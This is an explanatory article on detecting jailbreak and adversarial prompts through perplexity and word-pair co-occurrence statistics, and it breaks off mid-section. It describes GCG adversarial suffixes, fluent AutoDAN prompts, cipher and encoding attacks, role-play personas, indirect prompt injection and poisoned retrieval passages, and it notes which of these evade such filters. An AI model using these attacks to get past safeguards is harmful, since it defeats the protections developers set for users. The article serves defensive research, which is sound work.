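# Detecting adversarial prompts by unusual word co-occurrence

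## What the filter looks for and how its errors are counted

An adversarial prompt is text that a person has written or a program has optimised to make a language model do what its developer has ruled out. A language model predicts, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue, and developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-building instructions. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets such a model to answer a request it should refuse. Some of these prompts contain runs of words and word fragments that rarely appear together in ordinary writing. A fairly simple program can measure how unusual these combinations are by comparing the prompt with statistics from normal text, and it flags the prompt when the resulting score passes a threshold.

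The attacker is usually the person typing, but not always. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct prompt injections (including jailbreaks), where the user enters the malicious text, from indirect ones, where the text is in an email or other outside source that the model reads on the user's behalf. A filter can score the user's text or the outside source. For an email assistant, it would score the retrieved email, since that is the part an outsider controls.

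### Four kinds of adversarial prompt

Attacks vary in how natural they look, from pure gibberish to the sort of persuasion a human con artist might try (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*). For a filter that measures strangeness, it helps to divide this range into four categories.

Adversarial prompts that look like gibberish come mostly from automated search. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for an adversarial suffix, a string added to the end of a harmful request. GCG selects the pieces of the suffix to make the model more likely to open its answer with agreement. It doesn't select for readability, so the result tends to be a jumble of word fragments, stray punctuation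 and scraps of code. The paper reports success rates of up to 84% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% against Claude. Hu, Wu and colleagues, in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, observe that the improbable pieces tend to form one unbroken run, which makes them easier to detect.

An attacker can also constrain the optimiser to keep the text plausible, so that the output reads fluently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists sufficiently low perplexity (a measure of improbability, defined below) among the constraints that attackers add. AutoDAN, a well-known method of this kind, produces readable prompts. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that a fluent prompt is less likely to trigger a filter.

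The third kind is enciphered or encoded text, such as a request written in base64, Morse code or a simple letter-substitution cipher. According to NIST, such prompts exploit a gap between what the model learned to read and what its safety training covered. How unusual they look depends on the encoding. Base64 resembles noise, whereas a request in a less common language is normal text in that language and looks unusual only against an English baseline.

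Finally, some adversarial prompts are requests in plain language, typically role-play, in which the user asks the model to speak as, for example, a criminal or an AI without restrictions. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques, lists role-play among the most used approaches. Each word in such a prompt can follow naturally from the one before it, so a word-pair filter has very little to detect.

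All four are still used as test cases. *TERM* (2026) tests its proposed defence against seven families of jailbreak, including GCG, AutoDAN, a cipher attack and a persona prompt.

### Tokens, word pairs and perplexity

A token is the unit a language model reads: a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A bigram is two adjacent words or tokens in order. Words co-occur if they appear within a fixed distance of each other, called the window, even if they aren't adjacent. In "the water of Walden Pond", "water" belongs to the bigrams "the water" and "water of". With a window of two words on either side, it co-occurs with "the", "of" and "Walden".

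A pair counts as normal or unusual based on how often it occurs in a baseline corpus, a body of ordinary text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use a small one in *Speech and Language Processing*, made up of 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-finding system in Berkeley. The word "I" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the estimated probability of "want" after "I" is 827/2533, or 0.33. The word "food" never follows "to" in these sentences.

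That last count needs care, because a pair can be missing from a corpus and still be good English. Jurafsky and Martin's example is a corpus that contains "ruby" and "slippers" but happens to lack "ruby slippers". Filters therefore use smoothing, which gives unseen pairs a small probability instead of zero. (Some detectors score pairs by pointwise mutual information, which also takes into account how common each word is on its own.)

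Perplexity turns the probabilities of all the tokens in a text into one number. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$ is the probability of a token given everything before it. A bigram model looks only at the single preceding token. The division by $n$ matters: probabilities multiply, so without it every long prompt would look improbable merely for being long.

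If each word is a token, the four tokens in "I want to eat" have probabilities of 0.25 (for "I" at the start of a sentence), 0.33, 0.66 and 0.28 in the Berkeley data. Their natural logarithms are −1.39, −1.11, −0.42 and −1.27, which average about −1.05. The perplexity is the exponential of 1.05, or roughly 2.8, which can be read as the average number of equally likely continuations at each step. If "eat" is replaced with a token that follows "to" only once in ten thousand times, the last logarithm drops to −9.21 and the average to −3.03. This one odd token in four raises the perplexity to 20.7, about seven times its original value.

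These numbers are meaningful only relative to the model that produced them. Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on the same 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million words from the same newspaper. The model that used no context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the previous word had 170, and the one that used the previous two words had 109. The training corpus also matters. When they generated sentences from models trained on Shakespeare and on the *Journal*, the two sets had almost no phrases in common, so a filter with a newspaper baseline would flag much of Shakespeare as suspicious.

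### From prompt to decision

A working filter goes through five steps:

1. It splits the prompt into words or tokens.
2. It obtains a probability or a count for each token or pair. With bigrams this is a lookup in a stored table, as Boreiko and colleagues point out, and requires no neural network. Alternatively a language model reads the prompt and supplies the probabilities. Shi and colleagues note that this might cost nothing extra, since a model computes them anyway in normal use.
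3. It combines these values into one score, such as the perplexity of the whole prompt.
4. It compares the score with a threshold.
5. If the score is too high, the system blocks the prompt, logs it, or escalates it to a slower and more careful check.

The third step can obscure a short adversarial suffix. Suppose 180 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 precede a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 8,000. The perplexity over all 200 tokens is only about 36, and many innocent prompts would score higher. Windowed perplexity avoids this by scoring short stretches separately and keeping the highest value, which here would be close to 8,000.

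For the fourth step, the operator needs a rough idea of how attacks score. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) found that nearly 90% of their prompts with adversarial suffixes had a perplexity above 1,000. This suggests a threshold near 1,000 for their model and that kind of attack.

The choice in the fifth step changes how many mistakes are tolerable. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) thought refusing flagged prompts outright was too heavy-handed for the filter they tested, but that the filter could be useful if it sent suspicious prompts to other defences or helped to identify malicious users. NIST likewise recommends monitoring and logging, so that an operator can respond to attempted attacks as well as successful ones.

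### Counting the errors

A filter can err by flagging an ordinary prompt or by passing an adversarial one. Moving the threshold to reduce one type of error increases the other. The invented counts below illustrate this for 1,000 ordinary and 100 adversarial prompts, sorted by score.

| Perplexity | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Above 1,000 | 10 | 60 |
| 300 to 1,000 | 30 | 20 |
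| 100 to 300 | 160 | 10 |
| Below 100 | 800 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 |

With the threshold at 300, the filter flags the 40 ordinary and 80 adversarial prompts in the top two rows. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary prompts flagged, 40/1,000 or 4%. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of adversarial prompts flagged, 80/100 or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are adversarial, 80/120 or 67%. It depends on both the filter and the mix of prompts, and it falls sharply when attacks are rare.

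F1 combines precision and detection rate into their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80}{0.67 + 0.80} \approx 0.73$$

The harmonic mean stays low if either component is low, so a filter cannot earn a good F1 by flagging everything.

Raising the threshold to 1,000 cuts the false positive rate to 1% and the detection rate to 60%. Lowering it to 100 catches 90% of attacks and flags 20% of ordinary prompts. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. Equivalently, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Treating prompts in the same row of the table as tied gives an AUROC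 of 0.92.

The high area under the curve, 0.92, is somewhat misleading because about 0.76 of it comes from settings where the filter flags more than a fifth of ordinary prompts, and hardly anyone would want to run it that way. For a filter in front of a public chatbot, the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1% or below is usually more informative.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) shows what a bad curve looks like in practice. That work concerns malicious passages planted in a database that a model consults, and it tests whether perplexity can pick them out. Catching most of them meant flagging a large share of the clean passages too, and the suggested reason is that GPT-4 had written part of each malicious text, and written it well. (The paper names only a tokeniser, a program that splits text and assigns no probabilities, as the source of its perplexities, so the exact curve deserves some caution.)

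Readers also need to check which class a published figure counts as "positive". Boreiko and colleagues set their threshold for a true positive rate of 99.9%, meaning that 99.9% of natural texts pass the filter. In the more common usage, where attacks are the positives, this is a false positive rate of 0.1%. It does not measure how many attacks the filter catches.

### Unusual text and harmful text

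All of these scores measure how unusual a text is, not whether it is harmful, so they can flag harmless text and miss harmful text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example using GPT-2, a small and old language model. "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity only to 237. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045, above a threshold of 1,000, without changing the meaning.

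The filter's false positives are often innocent but untypical text. Shi and colleagues name code, web addresses and mathematics as content that naturally has high perplexity, and they doubt that one threshold can suit every topic. Jain and colleagues measured how often the filter flagged ordinary instructions, using five chat models to compute the scores. On average, the plain filter flagged 6.3% and the windowed version 8.9%. The plain filter's rate ranged from 2.7% to 11.1% depending on the model, under the same rule for setting the threshold.

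Jain and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests with no suffix attached, so every one of those requests passes by design. A request for bomb-making instructions in clear English gets through the filter, and the model itself has to refuse it.

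## Scoring word pairs against a baseline corpus

Linguists developed measures of word association decades before prompt screening. They mostly wanted to find collocations, pairs of words that occur together more often than their individual frequencies predict, so that dictionaries could list them. A prompt filter uses the same counts to find pairs that occur less often than predicted, or never. Most of the difficulties below arise because it is much harder to establish that a pair is abnormally rare than that it is abnormally common.

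Heidelberg University's lecture slides *Collocations* (2019) contrast "strong tea" with "powerful tea". Both phrases are grammatical and understandable, but English speakers say "strong tea".

### Pointwise mutual information

Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, borrowed a measure from information theory to put a number on this preference. For two words $x$ and $y$, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is

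$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

where $P(x)$ and $P(y)$ are the probabilities of the two words and $P(x,y)$ is the probability of finding them together. If the words had nothing to do with each other, they would meet with probability $P(x)P(y)$, so the fraction compares what happens in real text with what chance would produce.

In practice all of these probabilities come from counts. Sketch Engine, a tool for searching corpora, writes the formula directly in terms of the pair count $f(x,y)$, the word counts $f(x)$ and $f(y)$, and the corpus size $N$:

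$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log_2\frac{f(x,y)\,N}{f(x)\,f(y)}=\log_2\frac{O}{E}$$

Here $O$ is the observed count of the pair and $E=f(x)f(y)/N$ is the count expected by chance. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000,000 adjacent pairs, with "strong" occurring 1,000 times, "tea" 500 times and "strong tea" 50 times. The expected count is 1,000 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.5. The observed count is 100 times the expected count, so the PMI is log₂(100), or about 6.6.

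Each additional point means the pair is twice as common relative to chance. Mohammad and Hirst explain that a value near zero means the words occur together about as often as their separate frequencies predict. Church and Hanks found, as a very rough rule, that pairs scoring above 3 tended to be interesting. In 44 million words of Associated Press news from 1988, "set off" scored 6.2 and "set about" scored −0.6.

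PMI is known to overstate the association between rare words. Suppose two words each occur once in the million pairs, next to each other. The expected count by chance is 0.000001, so the PMI is 19.9, far above the score for "strong tea", even though the pair occurred only once. Church and Hanks therefore ignored every pair with a count of five or less, though they called that cutoff arbitrary and thought a significance test would be better. A prompt filter can't use the same cutoff, because the rare pairs are the ones it has to score.

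Another remedy is to multiply the PMI by the observed count:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(x,y)=O\,\log_2\frac{O}{E}$$

This is local mutual information. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), a study of prompts produced by an optimiser, uses it to rank tokens and credits it to Evert (2005). "Strong tea" now scores 332 and the single coincidence 19.9, a sensible order for a dictionary. The measure doesn't help a filter much, though, because the score shrinks to zero as $O$ does, so an unseen pair gets the same score as a pair that occurs exactly as often as chance predicts.

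### The log-likelihood ratio

*Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (Dunning, 1993) presents a measure that takes into account the amount of evidence. It compares two explanations of the same counts. In the first, "tea" is equally likely after "strong" and after any other word. The second allows the two rates to differ.

In the example, "tea" follows "strong" in $k_1=50$ of $n_1=1{,}000$ cases, a rate of $p_1=0.05$. It follows other words in $k_2=450$ of $n_2=999{,}000$ cases, a rate of $p_2\approx0.00045$. The pooled rate is $p=500/1{,}000{,}000=0.0005$. The log-likelihood ratio is

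$$-2\log\lambda=2\left[\log L(p_1,k_1,n_1)+\log L(p_2,k_2,n_2)-\log L(p,k_1,n_1)-\log L(p,k_2,n_2)\right]$$

with

$$\log L(p,k,n)=k\log p+(n-k)\log(1-p)$$

and natural logarithms. If the two rates are really the same, this quantity approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. "Strong tea" comes out at about 369. The single coincidence, which had by far the higher PMI, comes out at about 30.

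Dunning tried the method on 31,777 words of financial text from the Union Bank of Switzerland. The top pairs in his ranking were "the swiss", "can be", "previous year" and "mineral water". When he ranked the same pairs with Pearson's chi-squared test, the usual choice at the time, almost all of the top pairs had occurred only once, including "sees posibilities", a misspelling in the original. Pearson's test requires reasonably large expected counts, and 2,682 of the 2,693 pairs Dunning analysed were too rare for it. The other 11 all contained the word "the".

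The log-likelihood ratio is large whenever the rates differ, whether the pair is too common or too rare, so a filter must also compare $O$ with $E$ to determine which. Without that comparison, it would flag common pairs such as "strong tea" as severe anomalies.

### What a missing pair means

If a pair never occurs in the baseline, its PMI is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity. Every unseen pair therefore gets the same score, although some absences are much more informative than others.

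Suppose "powerful" occurs 800 times in the same million pairs. Chance predicts 800 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.4 occurrences of "powerful tea". When a count has an expected value of $E$ and the occurrences are independent, the probability of seeing none is about $e^{-E}$. That is 67% here, so the absence of "powerful tea" is what one would expect even if English speakers had no objection to the phrase. (They do object to it, but this corpus is too small to reveal that.)

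If two words occur 10,000 and 5,000 times, we would expect them to be adjacent 50 times by chance, and the probability of never seeing them adjacent is about 2 × 10⁻²². If they never are, something must be keeping them apart, most likely grammar. Church and Hanks found a milder case. In 15 million words of news, "a" appeared shortly before "doctors" 41 times, against about 84 expected by chance, presumably because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They could detect this shortage only because "a" is so common.

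For most word pairs, a small corpus can't show that the words occur together less often than chance. Church and Hanks considered two words that each occur 10 times per million. If the words were independent, the pair would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, or 0.0015 expected occurrences in their 15-million-word corpus. A count of zero therefore couldn't distinguish a pair that speakers avoid from one that nobody has had occasion to write. In a trillion-word corpus, the expected count would be 100, so a zero would be strong evidence that speakers avoid the pair. This is a good reason to build a filter on a very large baseline, as Boreiko and colleagues did with a trillion tokens from Dolma, an open collection of text.

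This problem is common in ordinary text. Dunning reports that words with a frequency below one in 50,000 make up about 20–30% of English newswire text. His sample of words that occurred between one and four times in half a million words of Reuters reports includes everyday words such as "winter", "meat", "tall" and "headache". The harmless phrase "winter headache" would have an expected count of at most 0.00003 in those reports.

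If words that rare were scattered independently through a text, between 36% and 51% of adjacent pairs would contain at least one. This is roughly the share of pairs for which a modest baseline has little evidence either way. In a million-word corpus, a word this rare occurs fewer than 20 times, so at most 19 different words can be recorded after it. Dunning gives no figure for the share of unseen pairs, which would differ because many rare words follow "the" or "of" in pairs that the baseline does contain.

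A pair may also be missing only because of the type of text in the baseline. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) counts short token sequences in RedPajama, an open collection of 1.3 trillion tokens. "Published on Feb" never appears in the Wikipedia part but appears several thousand times in the parts taken from the general web. The phrase is typical of blog headers, and Wikipedia articles seldom begin that way.

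### Smoothing

An adversarial prompt may consist largely of word pairs that don't appear in the baseline corpus. Its score then depends mostly on the smoothing rule, so the choice of rule matters more for a filter than for most other uses of these statistics.

The simplest rule adds one to every count. If the vocabulary has $V$ words,

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{f(x,y)+1}{f(x)+V}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000, the probability of "tea" after "strong" falls from 50/1,000, or 0.05, to 51/51,000, or 0.001. The rule moves probability from observed pairs to tens of thousands of unobserved ones, which distorts the estimates too much for most purposes. Adding a smaller constant distorts them less.

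Interpolation mixes the pair's probability with the word's overall probability:

$$P(y\mid x)=\alpha\,\frac{f(x,y)}{f(x)}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{f(y)}{N}$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, "tea" after "powerful" gets a probability of 0.00005 instead of zero. Dividing by the overall probability of "tea" and taking the logarithm gives log₂(0.1), or −3.3. But every other unseen pair gets the same score, whether it was expected to occur 0.4 times or 50 times.

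A filter can preserve that difference by adding the same constant to the observed and expected counts, for example one half:

$$s(x,y)=\log_2\frac{O+0.5}{E+0.5}$$

When there is little evidence, the constants dominate and keep the score near zero. The table compares this score with the other measures on four pairs from an imaginary corpus of a million pairs.

| Pair | Observed | Expected | PMI | Log-likelihood ratio | Smoothed score |
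|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "strong tea" | 50 | 0.5 | 6.6 | 369 | 5.7 |
| Two words that occur once each, together | 1 | 0.000001 | 19.9 | 30 | 1.6 |
| "powerful tea" | 0 | 0.4 | −∞ | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Two common words that never meet | 0 | 50 | −∞ | 101 | −6.7 |

A tiny constant can do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues score a sequence of tokens by averaging, over its positions,

$$\log\frac{\mathrm{Count}(n\text{-gram})+\epsilon}{\mathrm{Count}(\text{prefix})+\epsilon}$$

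where an n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens, the prefix is the same run without its last token, and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$. Take pairs ($n=2$) and a first token with a count of 1,000. A pair that occurs once contributes −6.9 and an unseen pair −25.3. One missing pair therefore pulls the average down far more than a pair that is merely rare.

If the first two tokens of a three-token run never occur together in the corpus, the full run doesn't either, and the fraction becomes $\epsilon/\epsilon=1$. Its logarithm is zero, the highest score available, so a prompt made up entirely of unseen pairs would look perfectly predictable. Zhang and colleagues scored quiz questions and their answers, where this is presumably rare. In an optimiser's output it could happen at nearly every position, so anyone adapting the formula to adversarial prompts would have to treat unseen prefixes separately.

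### Adjacent pairs and wider windows

Church and Hanks counted how often one word came before another within a window of five words, which allows four positions for the later word. They chose five as a compromise, since small windows pick out fixed expressions and large ones pick out words on related subjects. They counted each order separately, and found "bread" before "butter" 15 times and after it once. The two words were always two words apart, with "and" in between, so counting only adjacent pairs would miss them. "Man" and "woman" occurred at varying distances.

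A wider window gives a filter more pairs to score. A prompt of 20 tokens has 19 adjacent pairs, but 70 pairs if each token is matched with the next four. An odd token in the middle affects two of the adjacent pairs, or eight with the wider window. The counts expected by chance are also larger, at 1.6 for "powerful" within the four words before "tea" and 0.4 for "powerful" directly before it, so finding none in the corpus is slightly stronger evidence that the pair is unusual.

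A wide window largely misses grammar. A jumble of words on one subject looks fairly normal through it, because such words do occur near each other. Optimisers sometimes produce these jumbles. One of the prompts that Rakotonirina and colleagues print makes a model write that antibodies attack the body's own tissues. The prompt is unreadable, but it contains both "autoimmune" and "antibodies", a common combination in any baseline with some medical text. Adjacent pairs would probably expose the jumble better. I expect a wide window to work better on a grammatical sentence that wanders between unrelated subjects, if such a sentence should be flagged at all.

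Another option is to count longer runs of tokens, but the counts quickly become sparser as the runs get longer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, runs of three or four tokens typically worked better than shorter ones, but runs of five did worse because so many of them never appeared, even in 1.3 trillion tokens.

### From pair scores to a prompt score

The pair scores can be combined into one number in several obvious ways, each with an obvious flaw. In the invented prompts below, an ordinary pair scores 2, an odd pair in an attack scores −5, and no odd pair appears in the baseline corpus.

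| Prompt | Mean | Minimum | Share of unseen pairs | Worst 10-pair window (mean) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, 60 pairs, one of them a rare name scoring −6 | 1.9 | −6 | 2% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary, 5 pairs, two of them unseen and scoring −3 | 0.0 | −3 | 40% | 0.0 |
| 50 ordinary pairs and a 10-pair suffix | 0.8 | −5 | 17% | −5.0 |
| 490 ordinary pairs and a 10-pair suffix | 1.9 | −5 | 2% | −5.0 |
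| 60 pairs, with 10 odd ones spread evenly | 0.8 | −5 | 17% | 0.6 |

The mean barely separates the long prompt with a suffix from the ordinary prompt with a rare name, and it ranks the short ordinary prompt as the most suspicious. The minimum depends on a single pair, so one unusual surname affects it more than an entire suffix. The share of unseen pairs doesn't account for how surprising each absence is, and it is also unreliable on short prompts. The worst window detects both suffixes, as windowed perplexity would, but it largely misses odd pairs that are spread out.

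Averaging raw counts instead of logarithms is worse still. Zhang and colleagues give counts for five three-token runs from a question about the *Communist Manifesto*. Four of the runs each occur between about 4,600 and 56,000 times in the collection, while "Manifesto", which the tokeniser splits into three tokens, occurs about 1.6 million times. The mean of the five counts is about 344,000, and it would fall by only 3% if "for the Communist" had never occurred. Taking logarithms first prevents one very common sequence from dominating the mean.

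The share of unseen pairs is a cruder score than the others, but it can work well on longer stretches of text, even though a single unseen pair means little. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of pairs in ordinary prompts are unseen and 90% of pairs in optimised suffixes are. Each unseen pair then multiplies the odds of a suffix by nine. If one stretch of text in a thousand belongs to a suffix, one unseen pair raises the probability from 0.1% to only 0.9%. Five in a row multiply the odds by 9⁵, or 59,049, and raise the probability to about 98%.

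That calculation wrongly treats the pairs as independent. Unseen pairs in ordinary text cluster, for instance in a list of chemical names or a line of code, so five in a row are much weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. These clusters are also the main source of false positives for the worst-window score. Longer prompts are more likely to be wrongly flagged because they contain more windows. If each separate window of ordinary text has a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, a prompt with 100 such windows has a 9.5% chance of being flagged. An operator could compensate by setting a stricter threshold for longer prompts.

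### Comparing a prompt's whole set of pairs

The measures so far score each pair and then combine the results. A filter can also compare all the pairs in the prompt with those in the baseline at once, an idea that comes from work on word meaning. Dagan, in a chapter on word similarity, represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers that records how often the word occurs with every other word in the vocabulary. Two words are similar if their vectors are similar. A filter can build the same kind of vector for a prompt, with one entry for each pair, and compare it with the baseline's vector.

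Jaccard similarity uses only which pairs occur, and ignores how often. If $A$ is the set of pairs in the prompt and $B$ the set in the baseline,

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

which is the number of pairs they share divided by the number of different pairs in either. Cosine similarity also uses the counts $a_i$ and $b_i$ of each pair:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

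Jensen-Shannon divergence turns the counts into proportions $P$ and $Q$, and measures how far each is from their average $M=(P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

It is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when the prompt and the baseline have no pair in common. High values are therefore suspicious, whereas for Jaccard and cosine, low values are.

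In a toy example, a baseline of 100 pairs contains "I want" 40 times, "want to" 30, "to drink" 20 and "strong tea" 10. The prompt "I want strong tea" contains the pairs "I want", "want strong" and "strong tea".

- **Jaccard:** the prompt shares two pairs with the baseline, and there are five different pairs in total, so the similarity is 2/5, or 0.40.
- **Cosine:** the numerator is 1 × 40 + 1 × 10 = 50. The denominator is √3 × √3,000, or about 94.9. The similarity is 0.53, and most of it comes from "I want".
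- **Jensen-Shannon:** each of the prompt's pairs has a proportion of 1/3, while the baseline's proportions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The two sums are 0.495 and 0.439, and half of their total is 0.47.

Replacing "strong" with "weak" gives "I want weak tea", which is just as ordinary a sentence but shares only one pair with the baseline. Jaccard similarity drops from 0.40 to 0.17, cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.42, and the divergence rises from 0.47 to 0.64.

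One word caused all of this because it belonged to two of the prompt's three pairs, whereas in a 100-pair prompt it would have belonged to two of 100. Random variation also affects short prompts more. If each ordinary pair independently has a 10% chance of being unseen, a three-pair prompt has a 27% chance of containing at least one unseen pair, which would make its unseen share 33% or more. For a 100-pair prompt, the share would usually be between 4% and 16%. Any fixed threshold strict enough to be useful on long prompts will therefore flag many short ones.

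Jaccard similarity also favors longer prompts when the baseline is much larger than any prompt, as a realistic baseline is. Suppose the baseline has 100 million distinct pairs. An ordinary prompt with 10 distinct pairs, all in the baseline, has a similarity of 10 in 100 million. A more unusual prompt with 100 distinct pairs, only half of them in the baseline, has a similarity of about 50 in 100 million, five times as high, because it is longer. Dividing the number of shared pairs by the number of distinct pairs in the prompt fixes this, but that is the share of the prompt's distinct pairs that the baseline contains, which the filter could have counted without using Jaccard similarity.

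Jensen-Shannon divergence also barely separates prompts with rare pairs from prompts with unseen ones. If a prompt has three pairs, each with a baseline proportion of one in a million, the divergence is about 0.99997. If none of the prompt's pairs appear in the baseline, it is 1. That difference is too small for a useful threshold. These measures make more sense for comparing collections of similar size, such as a long document and a sample of ordinary documents. For single prompts, pair scores with sensible smoothing seem better to me, since they at least distinguish informative absences from uninformative ones.

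### Evidence from real prompts

No published study appears to test a plain collocation-similarity filter on language-model prompts, though one may well exist under another name. (CoCoTen also starts from co-occurrence counts but goes further, classifying prompts by their co-occurrence matrices.) The closest evidence comes from two studies with other aims.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether n-gram counts could predict when a model would answer a question incorrectly. On open-domain questions, where the model had no passage to consult, counts from the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.6, slightly better than guessing. On questions about a supplied passage, the counts had no measurable relation to correctness. N-gram counts could still be useful in a prompt filter, because the questions in this test were all normal English and differed little in familiarity, whereas an optimised suffix can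 differ enormously from ordinary text.

Rakotonirina and colleagues studied that larger difference. They had the model Pythia-6.9B continue passages from Wikipedia, then used a variant of GCG to search for 10-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations. This gave them 208 natural prompts, each with an optimised counterpart. They looked up the bigrams of both in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. Most of the bigrams in the optimised prompts never occurred there, unlike those in the natural prompts. But the bigrams that joined the end of an optimised prompt to the start of the model's continuation were about as common as in natural text.

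This is good evidence that GCG-style searches produce word pairs that don't appear even in a very large corpus. It is weaker evidence that a filter would work, because the researchers compared frequency distributions without setting a threshold or counting false positives. Their prompts were also harmless and garbled throughout, rather than readable requests with a suffix attached. The comparison probably understates how often natural prompts contain unseen pairs, since the Pile includes Wikipedia and many of these prompts' bigrams may have been counted in the same articles they came from. Messages from real users, with their typos, product names and fragments of code, would be a much harder test.

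## Word-frequency detectors for altered text before chat models

Researchers used corpus counts to detect manipulated text well before anyone attacked a chat model. They first looked for people hiding their meaning from surveillance software, and later for programs that altered text to fool a classifier, a model that assigns a label such as "positive review" or "spam". Most of the accuracy figures below are mainly of historical interest because they describe small classifiers with a few fixed labels. The methods are still worth knowing, partly because two of them rely on opposite findings about word frequency.

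### Substituted words in intercepted messages

When an agency scans large volumes of email for words on a watchlist, a sender can try to avoid detection by replacing a word such as "attack" with an innocuous one. Fong, Roussinov and Skillicorn (2008), in *Detecting Word Substitutions in Text*, considered a sender who chooses a substitute about as common as the original word. Counting single words then doesn't reveal the substitution, so the detector has to check whether each word fits its sentence.

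Their running example is "we expect that the attack will happen tonight", with "campaign" in place of "attack". Adjacent pairs don't expose the change. Yahoo, whose page counts served as the baseline, found "the campaign" on 22.8 million pages and "the attack" on only 19.1 million. This is a general problem, because almost every English word has a very common word on either side of it, and very common words go with nearly anything. Fong and colleagues therefore compared the suspect word with more of its sentence:

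- **Sentence oddity** is the number of pages that contain all the other words but not the suspect one, divided by the number that contain them all. A word that doesn't belong gives a high ratio. (This is the "enhanced" version, which worked better than the original.)
- **Left and right phrase counts** cover the exact phrase from the suspect word to the nearest content word on each side, such as "attack will happen".
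- **Hypernym oddity** replaces the word with a more general term, as "feline" is for "cat", and measures how much the page count rises. A word that fits its sentence usually sounds stranger when generalised, so the count should fall.
- **Pointwise mutual information (PMI)** appears here upside down and without its logarithm, so high values are suspicious.

The table shows the example values, followed by how well each measure worked alone on sentences from emails at Enron, a bankrupt energy company. The PMI values, in billions, are for the suspect word followed by "will happen". The error rates for hypernym oddity use the average over a word's hypernyms, and those for PMI use the highest value over all neighbouring phrases.

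| Measure | "attack" | "campaign" | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentence oddity | 1.4 | 2.5 | 72% | 23% |
| Left phrase count | 50 | 77 | 56% | 33% |
| Right phrase count | 9,260 | 132 | 84% | 52% |
| Hypernym oddity | −1,110,000 | 340,000 | 43% | 21% |
| Inverted PMI | 363 | 24,417 | 49% | 24% |

None of these measures would make a good filter alone, and in the example, the left phrase count changes in the wrong direction. But the measures fail on different sentences, so combining them helps a great deal. A decision tree, which applies a series of thresholds learned from labelled examples, detected 95% of the altered Enron sentences with a false positive rate of 11%. On the Brown corpus, a collection of more formal writing from 1961, it detected 84% with a false positive rate of 16%.

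The detector probably does better on the test sentences than it would on messages altered by people. A program made the test sentences by replacing the first noun with the next noun on a frequency list, which produced grammatical errors that a human sender would have corrected, such as "an vote will assist you" and "if you have this men".

False positives were the main obstacle to using the method. If one sentence in a million contains a substitution, a 10% false positive rate flags about 100,000 unaltered sentences along with the altered one. Judging whole messages helps somewhat. At that rate, if errors are independent, a rule that flags a ten-sentence message for any one suspicious sentence would flag 65% of unaltered messages, and a rule that requires three would flag 7%. (The paper gives about 1.2%, which is closer to the figure for four.) However, the three-sentence rule would catch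 only about a fifth of messages with a single altered sentence.

### Paraphrases and Web 1T counts

An adversarial example for a text classifier is a text that someone has altered so that it means the same thing to a human but the classifier gives it a different label. A spammer might use one to get past a spam filter, or a company might use one to get fake reviews classified as genuine praise.

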